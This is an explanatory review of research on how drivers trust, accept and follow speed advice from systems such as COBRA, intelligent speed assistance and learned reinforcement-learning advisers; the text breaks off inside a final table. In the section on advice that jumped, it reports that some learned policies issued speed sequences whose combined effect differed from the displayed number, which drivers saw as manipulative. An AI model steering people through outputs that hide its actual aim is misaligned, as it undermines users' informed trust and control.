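# How drivers respond to AI speed advice: trust, frustration and acceptance

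## What is speed advice, and how are trust and acceptance measured?

Speed advice is a recommendation to drive at, above or below a certain speed, which the driver is free to ignore. It reaches the driver through the dashboard, a windscreen display, a loudspeaker or a phone. The car does not adjust its own speed in response, so any benefit depends on what the driver does. Researchers use driving simulators, road trials, surveys and interviews to study when drivers follow the advice, and when they distrust it, resent it or switch it off.

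In a typical case, a driver is doing 120 km/h on a two-lane motorway, with a clear road ahead and cars moving freely in the next lane. An icon with the number 80 lights up on the instrument panel, and a recorded voice says "Slow down to 80." Nothing in view explains why. Yang (2025), in *Driver's Response to Speed Advisory System and Implications on Traffic Performances*, put people in this position in a simulator at Delft University of Technology, using a simplified version of an adviser called COBRA (Cooperative Breakdown Prevention Algorithm). COBRA tracks cars that share their position and speed over a data link, and groups them into clusters. When the flow in a cluster heading for a bottleneck passes a set threshold, COBRA calculates a lower speed at which the traffic should stay stable and works out where each car has to start slowing. It follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning.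 The advice comes before a jam has formed, and if enough drivers slow down, none will form, so a driver who follows the advice may never see the reason for it.

The advice has to come early because slowing gently takes distance. Yang planned for a deceleration of 2 m/s². At that rate, slowing from 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) to 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) takes about 5.6 seconds and 154 metres ((33.3² − 22.2²) / (2 × 2)). Yang also allowed 2.5 seconds for the driver to react, which adds another 83 metres at 120 km/h.

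### Informing, warning, recommending and intervening

Some systems that deal with speed do not give advice in this sense. The European Union's (2023) technical rules for intelligent speed assistance (ISA) define three functions. A system informs when it shows the driver the speed limit it has detected, warns when it alerts the driver that the speedometer reading is above that limit, and intervenes when it tries to hold the car's speed down itself.

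A recommendation is a speed to drive, which can be well below the limit, as with the voice advice to drive 80 on a road with a limit of 120. Drivers who ignore COBRA are therefore usually doing nothing illegal, whereas those who ignore an ISA warning are usually speeding.

Systems that inform, warn or recommend count as advisory because they leave the car's speed to the driver. The line between advisory and intervening systems is not sharp. According to a summary by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a draft of the EU rule allowed warning sounds, a vibrating accelerator, a stiffer accelerator or outright speed control. A stiffer accelerator pushes back against the driver's foot, but the driver can press through it.

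The University of Twente's *Connected Cruise Control (CCC)* advises drivers on speed, lane and following distance but leaves them in charge. According to its description, the system has no beneficial effect if the driver does not respond.

### What the systems sense and what the driver sees

ISA compares the car's speed with the local speed limit, which it gets from a camera that reads road signs, a digital map combined with satellite positioning, or both. The dashboard shows a copy of the sign, and if the car exceeds the limit, the driver gets a flashing symbol, a sound or a signal through the pedal. The software that recognises signs is often a trained image classifier, so ISA may well contain machine learning, but the comparison that triggers the warning doesn't use it.

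One device can give advice for saving energy, catching a green light and keeping a distance. Chada, Görges and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Driving Performance and User Acceptance*, built such a device for electric cars. A projection on the windscreen shows the current speed and an arrow. A green arrow pointing up means speed up, a red one pointing down means slow down, and the arrow's length shows by how much. Small icons give the reason, such as a stop sign ahead or the seconds left on a traffic light.

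To save energy, the device uses the hills, curves and speed limits along the route. Before the trip, it computes a speed profile that balances travel time against battery use. On the road, it recalculates in steps of 0.2 seconds, looking 20 steps ahead.

For green lights, the device receives messages from roadside units with the timing of the next signal. Suppose the light is 300 metres away, will turn green in 20 seconds and red again in 40. A car arrives on green if it averages between 300/40 = 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) and 300/20 = 15 m/s (54 km/h). The device limits that range to the speeds the road allows, say 30 to 50 km/h, and picks the lowest, because driving slower generally uses less energy. The lower limit keeps the car from slowing the traffic behind it to a crawl. If no allowed speed would get the car there on green, it has to stop, and the device falls back on the energy profile.

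For advice on distance, a radar or laser sensor measures the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. Engineers usually express the gap as time headway, which is the gap divided by the driver's own speed. At 90 km/h, or 25 m/s, a gap of 30 metres is a headway of 30/25 = 1.2 seconds. At 50 km/h the same gap is almost 2.2 seconds, so a rule in seconds suits roads with different speeds better than a rule in metres. Chada and colleagues set a minimum headway plus a fixed standstill distance, and their device sounds an alert when the driver gets too close. The engineers wrote down what counts as good driving, and a solver finds the speed that scores best, so the advice comes entirely from optimisation rather than from learning on data.

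The clearest example of machine learning in speed advice is in smoothing traffic. Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons in Cooperation*, tested advisers that run on a policy, a rule for choosing advice, learned by trial and error in simulated traffic. The policy uses the state of the car and its surroundings to choose a speed. The driver sees this speed as a red line on the speedometer, inside a green band reaching 1 m/s to either side, and tries to keep the needle in the green. Each piece of advice stays fixed for a hold time of 5, 7 or 10 seconds to give the driver time to react. Learned advisers are still the exception, and He, Laval and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies*, found that work on smoothing traffic had taken up AI more slowly than other transport research.

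### Stop-and-go waves

Smoothing advice is meant to reduce stop-and-go waves, which are bands of braking that travel backwards through dense traffic, often with no visible cause. One driver brakes a little, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and some way back a car comes to a standstill. Cars then leave the front of the queue while others join the back, so the queue moves upstream. He et al. give its usual speed as 10 to 20 km/h. Some waves travel tens of kilometres, and the flow out of one can be up to a quarter below what the road could otherwise carry.

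Huang and Hu (2025), in *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, studied a mathematical model of drivers following one another. At some densities the model has two stable patterns, free flow and stop-and-go, and traffic in either one tends to stay there, so stop-and-go waves don't simply fade. In the model, speed advice that depends on traffic density can make the stop-and-go pattern dissolve. On a road, the advice works only through drivers who follow it.

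A single car can do some of this work. A driver who keeps a nearly constant speed, and lets the gap in front grow and shrink, absorbs the speed changes of the cars ahead and gives the cars behind something steady to follow. For a wave that already exists, He and colleagues call the technique "slow-in" and "fast-out". If the wave is 2 km ahead and moving backwards at 15 km/h, a driver at 120 km/h reaches it after about 53 seconds, and a driver at 80 km/h after about 76 seconds. In those extra 23 seconds, cars keep leaving the front of the queue, while the slower driver and everyone held up behind have not yet joined the back. The queue may have cleared by the time they arrive, and the driver then speeds up promptly.

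Slowing down can also backfire by setting off a secondary wave further back. Even when it is the right thing to do, it looks to the driver like going needlessly slowly on an open road.

### Trust, acceptance and compliance

Much of the research on whether drivers accept speed advice takes its definition of trust from research on automation in general. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals under "uncertainty and vulnerability". For speed advice, trust is the driver's belief that the system will help in a situation where it could be wrong. Drivers can trust a system too much, for example by obeying a map with an outdated speed limit, or too little, by ignoring a correct warning. Lee and See use the term "calibration" for the match between trust and what the system can actually do.

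They also distinguish trust from behaviour. Trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", because workload, lack of time or the driver's confidence in their own judgement can also affect whether the driver relies on the system. *Trust Us*, a later paper on definitions of trust in AI, adds that people weigh their trust against perceived risk before they form an intention to rely on the system.

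Acceptance is a willingness to use the system in one's own driving. Adell, in a doctoral thesis at Lund University, tied it both to the intention to use a system and to making it part of one's driving once it is available. Acceptance implies some experience with the system, so researchers often use the term "acceptability" when people judge a system they have never tried, as in most opinion surveys. Adell, Várhelyi and Nilsson discuss this distinction.

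Compliance is how closely the driver's actual speed or distance matches the advice. It is the only one of these that affects traffic, and it can differ sharply from the others. Suppose two drivers hear "Slow down to 80" on the same clear road. One slows to 81 because the experimenter asked her to follow the advice, but she thinks it is pointless and would switch the system off in her own car. The other believes there is probably a jam ahead and would happily own the system, but he stays at 100 because a lorry is close behind him. Their speeds alone would wrongly suggest that she is the one who trusts and accepts the system.

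### How researchers measure them

Researchers measure compliance from speed traces, which record the car's speed and position many times a second. They calculate how long the driver took to start slowing, how hard they braked, what speed they settled at, or how much of the time they spent near the advised speed. Yang also calculated time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. It is easy to confuse with time headway. A driver doing 25 m/s, 30 metres behind a car doing 20 m/s, has a headway of 1.2 seconds but a time to collision of 6 seconds. Speed traces don't show why a driver slowed, since someone who slows to 80 may be following the voice or reacting to brake lights.

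Researchers have to ask drivers how they experienced a system. Hasan and colleagues gave their drivers two standard questionnaires after every trial. The score on the first, the Task Load Index, which NASA developed in the 1980s, is a weighted average of people's ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A lower score is better, but because frustration is only one of the six ratings, an irritating system can still score fairly well. The second, the System Usability Scale, has ten statements, alternately favourable and unfavourable, which people answer on a scale from 1 to 5. According to Song (2023), the score is calculated by subtracting 5 from the sum of the odd-numbered answers, subtracting the sum of the even-numbered answers from 25, adding the two results and multiplying by 2.5. The score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage.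 Answering "neutral" throughout gives a score of 50, while the average across products is about 68.

Neither questionnaire was made for cars. The best-known one made for them is the Van der Laan scale, which Van der Laan, Heino and de Waard published in 1997 in *A simple procedure for the assessment of acceptance of advanced transport telematics*. It has nine pairs of words, such as nice and annoying, with five steps between them. *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* describes the usual scoring, in which each answer counts from −2 to +2. The odd-numbered items give a score for usefulness and the even-numbered items give a score for satisfaction. Separate scores matter for speed advice because a driver may find it both useful and irritating.

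The scale is popular partly because it is short, but it has drawn criticism. In *Method-oriented systematic review on the simple scale for acceptance measurement*, Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues (2021) reviewed 128 articles that used it and found that many reported their methods poorly. *Assessing acceptance of electric automated vehicles after exposure* could not reproduce the split into usefulness and satisfaction with its own data, and notes that some of the word pairs, such as nice and annoying, are arguably not opposites. It also raises doubts about its trust questionnaire, which came from research on salespeople and asked about "promises and commitments" that a vehicle does not obviously make.

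Longer questionnaires are designed to explain acceptance as well as measure it. Chada and colleagues used two common models. The technology acceptance model predicts people's intention to use a system from how useful and how easy to use they find it. The theory of planned behaviour predicts intention from people's attitudes, what they think others would think, and whether they feel able to do it. Both models predict only intention, so they don't show whether someone who ticks "I would use this" in a laboratory will use the system in everyday driving.

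Interviews are the least tidy method but often the most informative, because drivers can bring up things that questionnaires don't cover. Hasan and colleagues held a short interview after each trial and a longer one at the end. A single researcher then sorted the answers into themes, so the themes depend on one person's interpretation.

Most of these measurements take place in simulators, where nobody gets hurt and every driver can meet exactly the same traffic. Yang could place the car in the next lane 0, 20, 40 or 60 metres ahead when the voice spoke, which no one could arrange on a motorway. But drivers also react to the experiment itself. In Yang's pilot test, the simulation stopped as soon as the driver changed lanes. Drivers could have seen this as a penalty for changing lanes, so Yang then let the simulation run for another five seconds. Hasan and colleagues told their participants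 to follow the advice unless it seemed unsafe, so we can't tell from their results whether people would follow it without being told to.

The deeper problem is that drivers in a simulator have little at stake, and Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability. A crash means starting the trial again, no angry driver is following behind, and nobody is late for work. A simulator can show whether drivers notice advice, understand it and manage to carry it out, and it can compare different displays or timings. It provides much weaker evidence of how many people would follow the advice on a real road, or whether they would still follow it after a month.

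## What did drivers say about a learned system that told them how fast to drive?

In *Lessons in Cooperation*, one of the fullest accounts of what drivers think of speed advice, Hasan and colleagues had 16 young drivers try nine versions of a learned adviser and interviewed them after each one. The drivers were lukewarm even about the versions they rated best. Their reasons are more useful than their ratings, because most of the reasons would apply to any device that recommends a speed. The drivers objected to plainly bad advice, but also to some advice that was probably good for the traffic.

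### Nine advisers on a ring road

Hasan and colleagues recruited ten men and six women through flyers and emails at their university. The volunteers were about 24 years old on average, with five or six years of driving experience. They were not paid and, as the researchers acknowledge, were probably keen on driving simulators. It is hard to know how far their views apply to older drivers, or to people with no interest in trying one.

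Each volunteer drove one of 40 cars on a single-lane ring road, about 640 metres round, in clear weather. Software drove the other 39. Traffic researchers often use a ring to represent an endless motorway. This ring was crowded. With the cars evenly spaced, each had 16 metres of road, which left a gap of 11 or 12 metres to the car ahead. *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same 16 drivers, gives 8.65 m/s (about 31 km/h, or 19 mph) as the best steady speed for this ring.

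The nine advisers came from pairing each of three learned policies with hold times of 5, 7 and 10 seconds. The basic policy chose a speed based on the driver's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. The other two added a correction to that speed, and one of them also accounted for how the driver had been responding.

Each trial began with 90 seconds without advice, so that stop-and-go waves could form, followed by 200 seconds with advice. The speedometer showed the red line and the green band, and drivers also saw their own speed as a large number that turned green when they were inside the band. After each trial, they filled in the questionnaires and answered questions about the drive. Drivers who crashed repeated the trial, and there were 14 crashes in all. Each driver used the nine advisers in a different random order, without knowing which was which or whether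 they differed at all.

The drivers knew what the advisers were for because the researchers had told them that the study was about reducing congestion. Someone who finds the same feature in a new car may know less about its purpose and have less patience with it.

### Too slow, too fast and the "sweet spot"

Drivers wanted advice close to the speed that felt right to them, which one driver called the "sweet spot". Some preferred 25 to 30 mph (40 to 48 km/h), while others preferred 30 to 35 mph (48 to 56 km/h). Some were also content to follow one car length behind the car ahead, while others wanted up to three. Hasan and colleagues recommend that advisory systems fit their speeds to the individual driver.

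On this ring, however, nobody could have kept up those speeds for long. A driver doing 30 mph while the rest of the traffic averages 19 gains almost 5 metres every second, so they would close a 50-metre gap in about ten seconds and then have to brake. Such braking keeps a traffic wave going, so an adviser that gave all drivers their preferred speed would help sustain the jam. Hasan and colleagues recognise this conflict and expect it to be a major challenge for designers, but they did not measure how far an adviser can accommodate drivers' preferences before it stops helping the traffic.

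Slow advice felt safe and left drivers in good control of the car, but it embarrassed them. One described the "pressure of seeing that long line of cars behind". Another said, "I feel like I was the one who was making this congestion". The cars behind were simulated and had no human drivers, so participants evidently brought this worry from real roads.

Drivers who felt responsible for holding up traffic were sometimes right. The driver who felt like the cause of the congestion was describing the basic policy with a 10-second hold. Drivers following that policy averaged only about 5 m/s (11 mph), far below what the ring could carry, so they really were holding people up. Another driver complained of not fitting in with the traffic when the advice was 20 mph and the road in front was empty, but 20 mph is almost exactly the best steady speed for the ring. (A driver who has fallen a long way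 behind may still need to go faster for a while.) The two situations look much the same from the driver's seat, with open road ahead and the red line low on the dial, and nothing on the display shows whether the advice is smoothing the traffic or blocking it.

All 16 drivers said that advice to go too fast made them very uncomfortable, and all 16 ignored it. The policies could recommend speeds up to 35 m/s (78 mph), and one driver recalled the advice jumping from 30 mph to 80. The ring had a radius of about 102 metres, so holding a car on it at 35 m/s would take a sideways acceleration of 12 m/s² (35² / 102), which is more than ordinary tyres can provide.

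Hasan and colleagues also trained policies that never went above 10 m/s, but they report that these failed with human drivers in the pilot test. The drivers' unanimous rejection of fast advice was therefore partly a reaction to the particular policies used, and a simple cap based on the curve of the road would have prevented the worst advice. Drivers who saw an absurd recommendation also lost faith in the adviser's abilities in general.

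### Advice that jumped, and advice that never moved

Drivers tolerated changes of less than 10 mph in the advised speed but particularly disliked bigger ones. The advised speed sometimes jumped by more than 50 mph under the basic policy, while jumps under the corrected policies were usually below 20 mph.

The time a driver needs to change speed may explain why 10 mph might be the limit. If a driver takes 2 seconds to react and then speeds up at 2 m/s², a change of 10 mph (4.5 m/s) takes a little over 4 seconds, which just fits into a hold of 5 seconds. Going from 15 to 50 mph takes almost 10 seconds, so with a hold of 5 or 7 seconds the advice may change again before the driver reaches the advised speed. One driver described "slamming down on the accelerator a lot of times" and never being satisfied with the speed reached.

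Some advisers' recommended speeds swung between about 15 or 20 mph and 50 or 60 mph. One driver who tried to keep up noticed that they ended up going a speed somewhere in the middle, and asked, "why doesn't it just put the bar there?" Another found following the advice pointless, because they would run into the back of the pack at the high speed and create a new pack at the low one.

That first driver had noticed something real. According to Hasan and colleagues, some of the policies did recommend sequences of speeds whose combined effect was a different, more useful speed. The researchers advise against this and say that drivers regard it as manipulative. The policies learned to do it because it worked in simulated traffic, not because anyone set out to trick drivers. Even so, the driver sees a number that differs from the speed the advice is meant to produce, and has no way of knowing that.

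Drivers also disliked advice that stayed the same for minutes, although it was easy to follow. They said that the adviser seemed "less reactive", and some wondered whether it was responding to them at all. They also thought it dangerous when the advised speed stayed the same as they closed in on the car ahead. One pointed out that it makes sense for the speed to change in congestion. Drivers asked for advice that changed with the traffic in small steps.

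This complaint barely showed up in the questionnaires. The basic policy with a 10-second hold had the best workload score of the nine advisers, 6.00, even though drivers told interviewers it was frustrating. Following a needle that hardly moves takes very little effort. Hasan and colleagues conclude from the interviews that drivers clearly preferred the corrected policies, though the scores do not show this preference. Their conclusion may be right, but the same research group designed those policies and interpreted the interviews.

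### How long should a piece of advice last?

The software in this study worked in steps of a tenth of a second. If the hold time is δ steps long, the advice *a* stays the same from step *t* to step *t* + δ − 1:

*a*(*t*) = *a*(*t* + 1) = … = *a*(*t* + δ − 1)

The policy chooses again at step *t* + δ, which is 5 seconds later when δ = 50. It may choose the same speed, so a short hold time does not always mean that the driver sees frequent changes. The hold time has other names, such as "guidance hold duration" in *Temporal Transfer Learning for Traffic Optimization with Coarse-grained Advisory Autonomy* (2023).

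A longer hold gives the driver time to notice the advice, reach the speed and stay there for a while, but the advice goes out of date. At 19 mph a car covers 86 metres in 10 seconds, and the gap in front may have closed by then. Sridhar and Wu (2021), in *Learning to Dissipate Traffic Jams with Piecewise Constant Control*, estimated the effect of longer holds on a smaller simulated ring with 22 cars. Without any help, the cars averaged 3.45 m/s. When a learned policy updated one car's acceleration every tenth of a second, the average rose to 4.3 m/s. It stayed above 4.2 m/s with holds of up to 5 seconds, and above 4.0 m/s with holds of up to 10. Going from 5 to 10 seconds lost only a modest part of the benefit, at least when software was driving the car.

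Sridhar and Wu thought that holding each piece of advice for 5 to 8 seconds would give people enough time. They based this on research into how quickly distracted drivers take back control from an automated car. That task differs from following speed advice, because drivers take over only once but have to adjust their speed repeatedly. Nobody had yet tested holds of this length on human drivers.

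Hasan and colleagues tested hold times of 5 and 7 seconds, and drivers found both too short. The table shows average scores for each hold time, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. The workload score is the unweighted average of the six ratings. For likelihood of use, drivers rated how likely they were to use the system on the highway, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

| Hold time | Most changes possible in 200 s | Workload (lower is better) | Usability (0 to 100) | Likelihood of use (1 to 5) |
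|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 39 | 10.39 ± 3.76 | 46.97 ± 22.41 | 1.85 ± 1.07 |
| 7 s | 28 | 8.81 ± 3.85 | 59.43 ± 19.86 | 2.23 ± 1.09 |
| 10 s | 19 | 6.49 ± 2.57 | 69.89 ± 19.45 | 2.81 ± 1.42 |

All three measures improve as the hold gets longer. Only the 10-second advisers reach the average usability score for products in general, about 68, and even they score slightly below the neutral point of 3 for likelihood of use. Drivers might have liked a 15-second hold even better, but the study tested none longer than 10 seconds.

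The interviews are consistent with this. One driver said that advisers with shorter holds required people to "do too much in too little time". Another was furious with the adviser ("You don't deserve to be telling me what to do") because its advice kept changing as soon as the car reached the right speed.

But the rows of the table differed in more than hold time, because the researchers trained a separate basic policy for each hold time and built the corrected policies on top of it. The 10-second advisers may have scored well partly because they happened to recommend calmer speeds. To settle this, an experimenter would have to give drivers the same kind of advice at different hold times.

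There is also a problem with Hasan and colleagues' analysis of variance. This method produces a ratio called F, which is large when the differences between conditions are large compared with the leftover variation. The p value is the probability of getting an F at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The same 16 people produced all the scores, and one person's scores tend to resemble each other. But they report their F values with 2 and 144 degrees of freedom, and 144 matches 16 drivers times nine trials, as though a different person had driven every trial.

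The reported numbers are also inconsistent. For the effect of policy type on workload, the researchers report F = 4.179 and p above 0.1, and conclude that there was no significant difference. With 2 and 144 degrees of freedom, that F gives a p value of about 0.02, which is significant by the usual standard.

The 144 is most likely a mistake. The companion paper gives the average workload score for each of the nine advisers, and analysing only those nine averages produces almost the same F values, with 2 and 4 degrees of freedom. F = 4.179 then corresponds to p = 0.105, which is consistent with the reported result and would resolve the contradiction. But an analysis of nine averages ignores how much the drivers differed from one another, so it can't show whether another group of drivers would respond in the same way. A better analysis would compare each driver's scores with that driver's other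 scores.

A rough check still suggests that the main effect is real. If we cautiously assume that each hold time had only 16 independent usability scores instead of 48, the standard error of the difference in score between the 5-second and 10-second holds is about 7.4 points. The difference itself is 23 points, or about three standard errors. The difference between the 7-second and 10-second holds is about 10 points, or one and a half standard errors, and could be chance.

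Hasan and colleagues suspect that the ideal hold time varies with the driver, the traffic and the size of the change, but they did not test an adviser that adjusts it. The arithmetic about jumps supports the idea, since a change of 5 mph needs far less time than one of 30 mph.

### When drivers stopped listening

Drivers checked the advice against what they could see and what they had learned about driving. One could not understand why the advice kept moving up and down by 5 mph when the cars in front were far away, and no longer knew how much of it to follow. Even small changes can apparently reduce trust if drivers see no reason for them. Another driver said the system went against "every basic instinct and foundation of driving my father taught me". A third would not buy a car with such a system without knowing why it recommended the speeds it did.

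This is a sensible way to judge safety, since people have little else to go on in a five-minute trial, but a poor way to judge whether the advice helps traffic. Ordinary driving causes stop-and-go waves, so advice that smooths them has to differ, at least sometimes, from what drivers would do anyway. The display showed only speeds, so drivers got no direct sign of whether they were improving the flow of traffic.

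Eight of the 16 drivers said they would ignore some or all of the advice because they had lost trust in it. All 16 had ignored advice that was dangerously fast, but losing trust in the system is a stronger reaction than rejecting one bad speed. One driver planned to treat very high speeds only as a hint to go a little faster. Others kept following the advice only because the study required it, and would otherwise have ignored it completely. Asked about one trial, a driver replied, "It was great once I opted to ignore all the inputs".

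The figure of eight is approximate, because the interviewers did not ask everyone a fixed list of questions and no second coder checked how the answers were sorted. One driver, P10, made the comments about the father, about not deserving to give orders and about ignoring all the inputs. These are among the most striking remarks, and one angry and eloquent participant can easily skew the impression given by a report on 16 people.

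Even drivers who kept listening did not simply obey. Over the trials, some worked out rules of their own:

- P16 first checked the gap to the car ahead. If it was large and the car was doing 30 mph or less, P16 would accept advice to go faster. Otherwise P16 accepted only advice to slow down.
- P07 ignored everything above 20 mph, whatever the gap. This driver had held a licence for a year or less and had nearly crashed in an early trial.
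- P04 tried to predict the adviser. Expecting a high speed to be followed by a low one, P04 sometimes disregarded the high one and waited.

A driver who accepts every recommendation to slow down but only some of those to speed up ends up driving slower than the system advised, and the gap in front grows. The corrected policies were trained on much simpler simulated drivers, which reacted after 2 to 6 seconds and then drove a fixed amount above or below the advised speed, with some random variation.

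P04's habit also raises a doubt about the experiment. Drivers expected each new adviser to behave like the earlier ones, so the first six may have influenced their reaction to the seventh. Hasan and colleagues found that trial order had no significant effect on the scores. Randomizing the order should have spread any influence evenly across the advisers, though that influence would still have blurred the differences between them. The drivers did not mind adapting, which they compared to getting used to an unfamiliar car.

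### The distraction of the display and the pleasure of green

Nine of the 16 drivers sometimes found it distracting to read advice from the speedometer. One said that "staring at the speedometer is not safe". Three of the nine said this was a serious problem only when the advice was demanding, for instance because it kept changing. A driver then has to look down, decide whether the new speed is reasonable and look up again, perhaps every 5 seconds. Some drivers coped by keeping the dial at the edge of their vision. This was less tiring, but they followed the advice less precisely.

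Drivers liked the green band because holding the needle exactly on a line is difficult. A few wanted the band wider. Drivers also liked the number that turned green, and one said it took less attention than the dial.

Some drivers treated following the advice as a game. P10 said that "seeing green is fun", and was disappointed when the advice changed before the number had turned green. Even "one little second of being green" would have made it less frustrating. This may explain part of the anger about short holds, since drivers who had just followed the advice immediately lost the reward. But P09 noticed that concentrating on the green band meant paying less attention to the traffic ahead.

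Hasan and colleagues tested only this display, but they asked drivers for alternatives. One driver suggested a voice or an indicator light, and the other 15 preferred something visual. Three of those 15 proposed a projection on the windscreen. Some drivers wanted to be told to speed up, slow down or keep their current speed instead of being given a number.

### What drivers would still use it for

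Drivers still saw uses for the advisers. Some liked having their own choice of speed confirmed. One wanted to put the system in the car of a younger sister who was learning to drive, because the more cautious advisers seemed likely to teach safe habits. Another would pay more attention to the advice in an unfamiliar place. None of these uses would do much about congestion. Confirming a driver's speed leaves the traffic as it was, and cautious advice, though it might suit a learner, made other drivers feel they were causing the jam.

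Some drivers in the simulator said they would follow such advice for the common good if someone could prove it worked, though this is easier to say in a simulator than to do on the road. One mentioned environmental benefits, and another liked the idea of everyone contributing to better traffic but added that some people "just don't care".

Hasan and colleagues published a later version of the study, again based on 16 drivers, in *IEEE Intelligent Transportation Systems Magazine* in 2025. The lead author's project page, *Human Compatible Driving*, marks the work as completed and lists no study in which drivers tried an adviser that followed the recommendations from these interviews.

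## How should speed advice be worded and delivered?

Some drivers who tried Hasan and colleagues' machine-learned adviser wanted a plain "speed up" or "slow down" instead of a number. *Information, assessment, or decision* (Picco, Stuiver and colleagues, 2025) compared numbers, judgements and instructions about speed and distance in a simulator at the University of Groningen, using fixed thresholds and no machine learning. Drivers drove best with instructions, but the effect was small, and for speed, instructions were the format they liked least.

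### Numbers, thumbs and instructions

Twenty-nine people aged 18 to 62 drove the same 11 km route four times, along rural roads, through a built-up area and on a motorway. Two small squares at the lower right of the dashboard gave feedback, one on speed and the other on distance. The squares stayed blank on one drive. On each of the others, they showed one of three types of feedback: the current speed in km/h and the gap in metres, a thumb pointing up or down, or the words "no change needed", "slow down" or "increase distance". The order varied from person to person. Participants knew the study was about feedback, but the researchers asked them only to drive as they would in the real world.

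The thumb turned down, or the instruction appeared, when the car was more than 5.4 km/h over the limit or its time headway fell below 1.2 seconds. To prevent flickering, the display changed back only when the car was less than 1.8 km/h over the limit or its headway exceeded 1.3 seconds.

The table shows the averages. The driving results come from 27 people and exclude two participants, one who missed a turn and one who was testing how fast the simulator would go. The acceptance score runs from 0 to 100 and averages five answers about whether the feedback was useful, easy to understand and something the driver would want to use.

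| Feedback | Average speed | Time above the limit | Time at under 2 s headway | Acceptance (speed) | Acceptance (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 km/h | 22.1% | 19.7% | – | – |
| Numbers | 67.9 km/h | 26.1% | 23.2% | 70.4 | 49.6 |
| Thumb | 67.7 km/h | 24.3% | 17.7% | 60.4 | 53.1 |
| Instruction | 66.8 km/h | 20.1% | 15.9% | 52.1 | 55.3 |

The four drives differed significantly in how long drivers spent above the limit and how long they spent too close to the car ahead, but not in average speed or average headway. On a motorway stretch with a 100 km/h limit, drivers averaged 101.5 km/h when given numbers and 99.0 km/h when given instructions.

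Driving was not significantly better with instructions than without feedback on any measure. Instructions significantly reduced speeding only relative to the average of all four drives, which the drive with numbers had raised. The clearest effect was that numbers made driving slightly worse, as people spent significantly more time above the limit with them than without feedback. Picco and colleagues suggest that seeing the exact figure made drivers feel safer, which is plausible but untested.

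The instructions may have shortened spells of speeding without preventing them. The car crossed the speed threshold about four times per drive whether or not the driver got instructions. But drivers spent 8.2% of the drive beyond that threshold without feedback and 4.9% with instructions. On a ten-minute drive, that is roughly 12 seconds per spell without feedback and 7 with instructions. The difference in total time just missed significance (p = 0.06), so this is weak evidence at most.

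For speed, drivers clearly preferred the number to the instruction, and some said afterwards that they disliked being told what to do or felt they could decide better than the car. For distance, the instruction scored slightly higher on acceptance than the other two, though the differences could easily be due to chance. One possible reason for this difference between speed and distance is that a gap in metres is hard to use, because "25 m" may be enough in town but too close on a motorway, and the driver has to work out which applies. An instruction saves that effort, whereas a driver who sees a speed and knows the limit needs no help comparing them.

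### Do drivers lack information or motivation?

Picco and colleagues designed the experiment partly to find out why people drive as they do. If numbers had improved driving, drivers would probably have been failing to notice their speed or distance. If the thumb had helped, they would have been noticing but misjudging it. If only instructions had helped, they would have known they were speeding but not connected this with a need to slow down. If nothing had helped, the most likely explanation would be that they did not want to drive differently.

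The thumb made no significant difference, and the instructions made little. Drivers also said they had no great difficulty judging their speed. Picco and colleagues conclude that speeding and close following are mainly problems of motivation. They also cite a road study by Mullen, Maxwell and Bédard, in which a financial reward reduced speeding with or without feedback, but feedback alone did not.

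The conclusion is reasonable for speeding, but the experiment supports it only indirectly because the researchers did not try to change the drivers' motivation. The thresholds also made the feedback less likely to show an effect. A driver doing 104 km/h in a 100 km/h zone could see a thumb up, yet the analysis counted this as speeding. A driver with a headway of 1.5 seconds could also see a thumb up, yet the analysis counted this as following too closely. The researchers did not track where drivers looked, so some may have paid little attention to the squares.

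The argument is even weaker for advice to slow down before a jam forms. Drivers normally know the speed limit, but they cannot know that traffic two kilometres ahead is about to break down. A driver who ignores COBRA's "Slow down to 80" may be willing to help but see no reason to do so.

### Beeps, pedals and speed limiters

A driver has to look at a dashboard symbol to notice it, but a sound or a push against the foot is hard to miss. In *ISA Interface Study*, Carsten, Ezenwa and colleagues (2020) compared five such designs for intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Thirty drivers (average age 43.5) first drove a 14 km route without ISA and then once with each design, in varying order. The route included every UK speed limit from 20 to 70 mph. To make the drivers feel hurried, the researchers played them phone messages, such as one from a delivery driver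 who was nearly at their house and needed a signature.

All five designs showed the speed limit on the dashboard, flashed it when the driver was speeding and sounded a "bong" when the limit changed. They differed in what else happened:

- The auditory warning played three high beeps every 5 seconds for as long as the driver was speeding.
- The resisting accelerator pedal, which normally takes a force of about 20 newtons to press, became much stiffer as the car passed the limit. Drivers could push through, and once they were 6% over the limit the force dropped to 30 newtons.
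- The vibrating pedal buzzed like a phone until the driver slowed down.
- The speed limiter held the car just below the limit unless the driver stamped on the pedal to override it.
- The last design combined the limiter with a pedal that vibrated after an override.

The beeps and the vibrating pedal only warn the driver, while the two limiters intervene. The resisting pedal falls in between, and systems like it are usually called supportive. In the table, frustration runs from 0 to 100, and satisfaction is the Van der Laan score, from −2 to +2. Annoyance runs from −50 (very pleasant) to +50 (very annoying), and drivers rated it twice, once as if they were alone and once as if they had a passenger beside them.

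| Design | Frustration | Satisfaction | Annoyance, alone | Annoyance, with passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ISA | 40.0 | – | – | – |
| Beeps | 55.4 | −0.78 | 15.5 | 24.4 |
| Resisting pedal | 43.5 | −0.08 | 3.2 | −1.5 |
| Vibrating pedal | 64.5 | −0.80 | 22.3 | 23.3 |
| Limiter with vibration | 47.6 | −0.53 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| Limiter alone | 37.4 | 0.23 | −3.5 | −13.3 |

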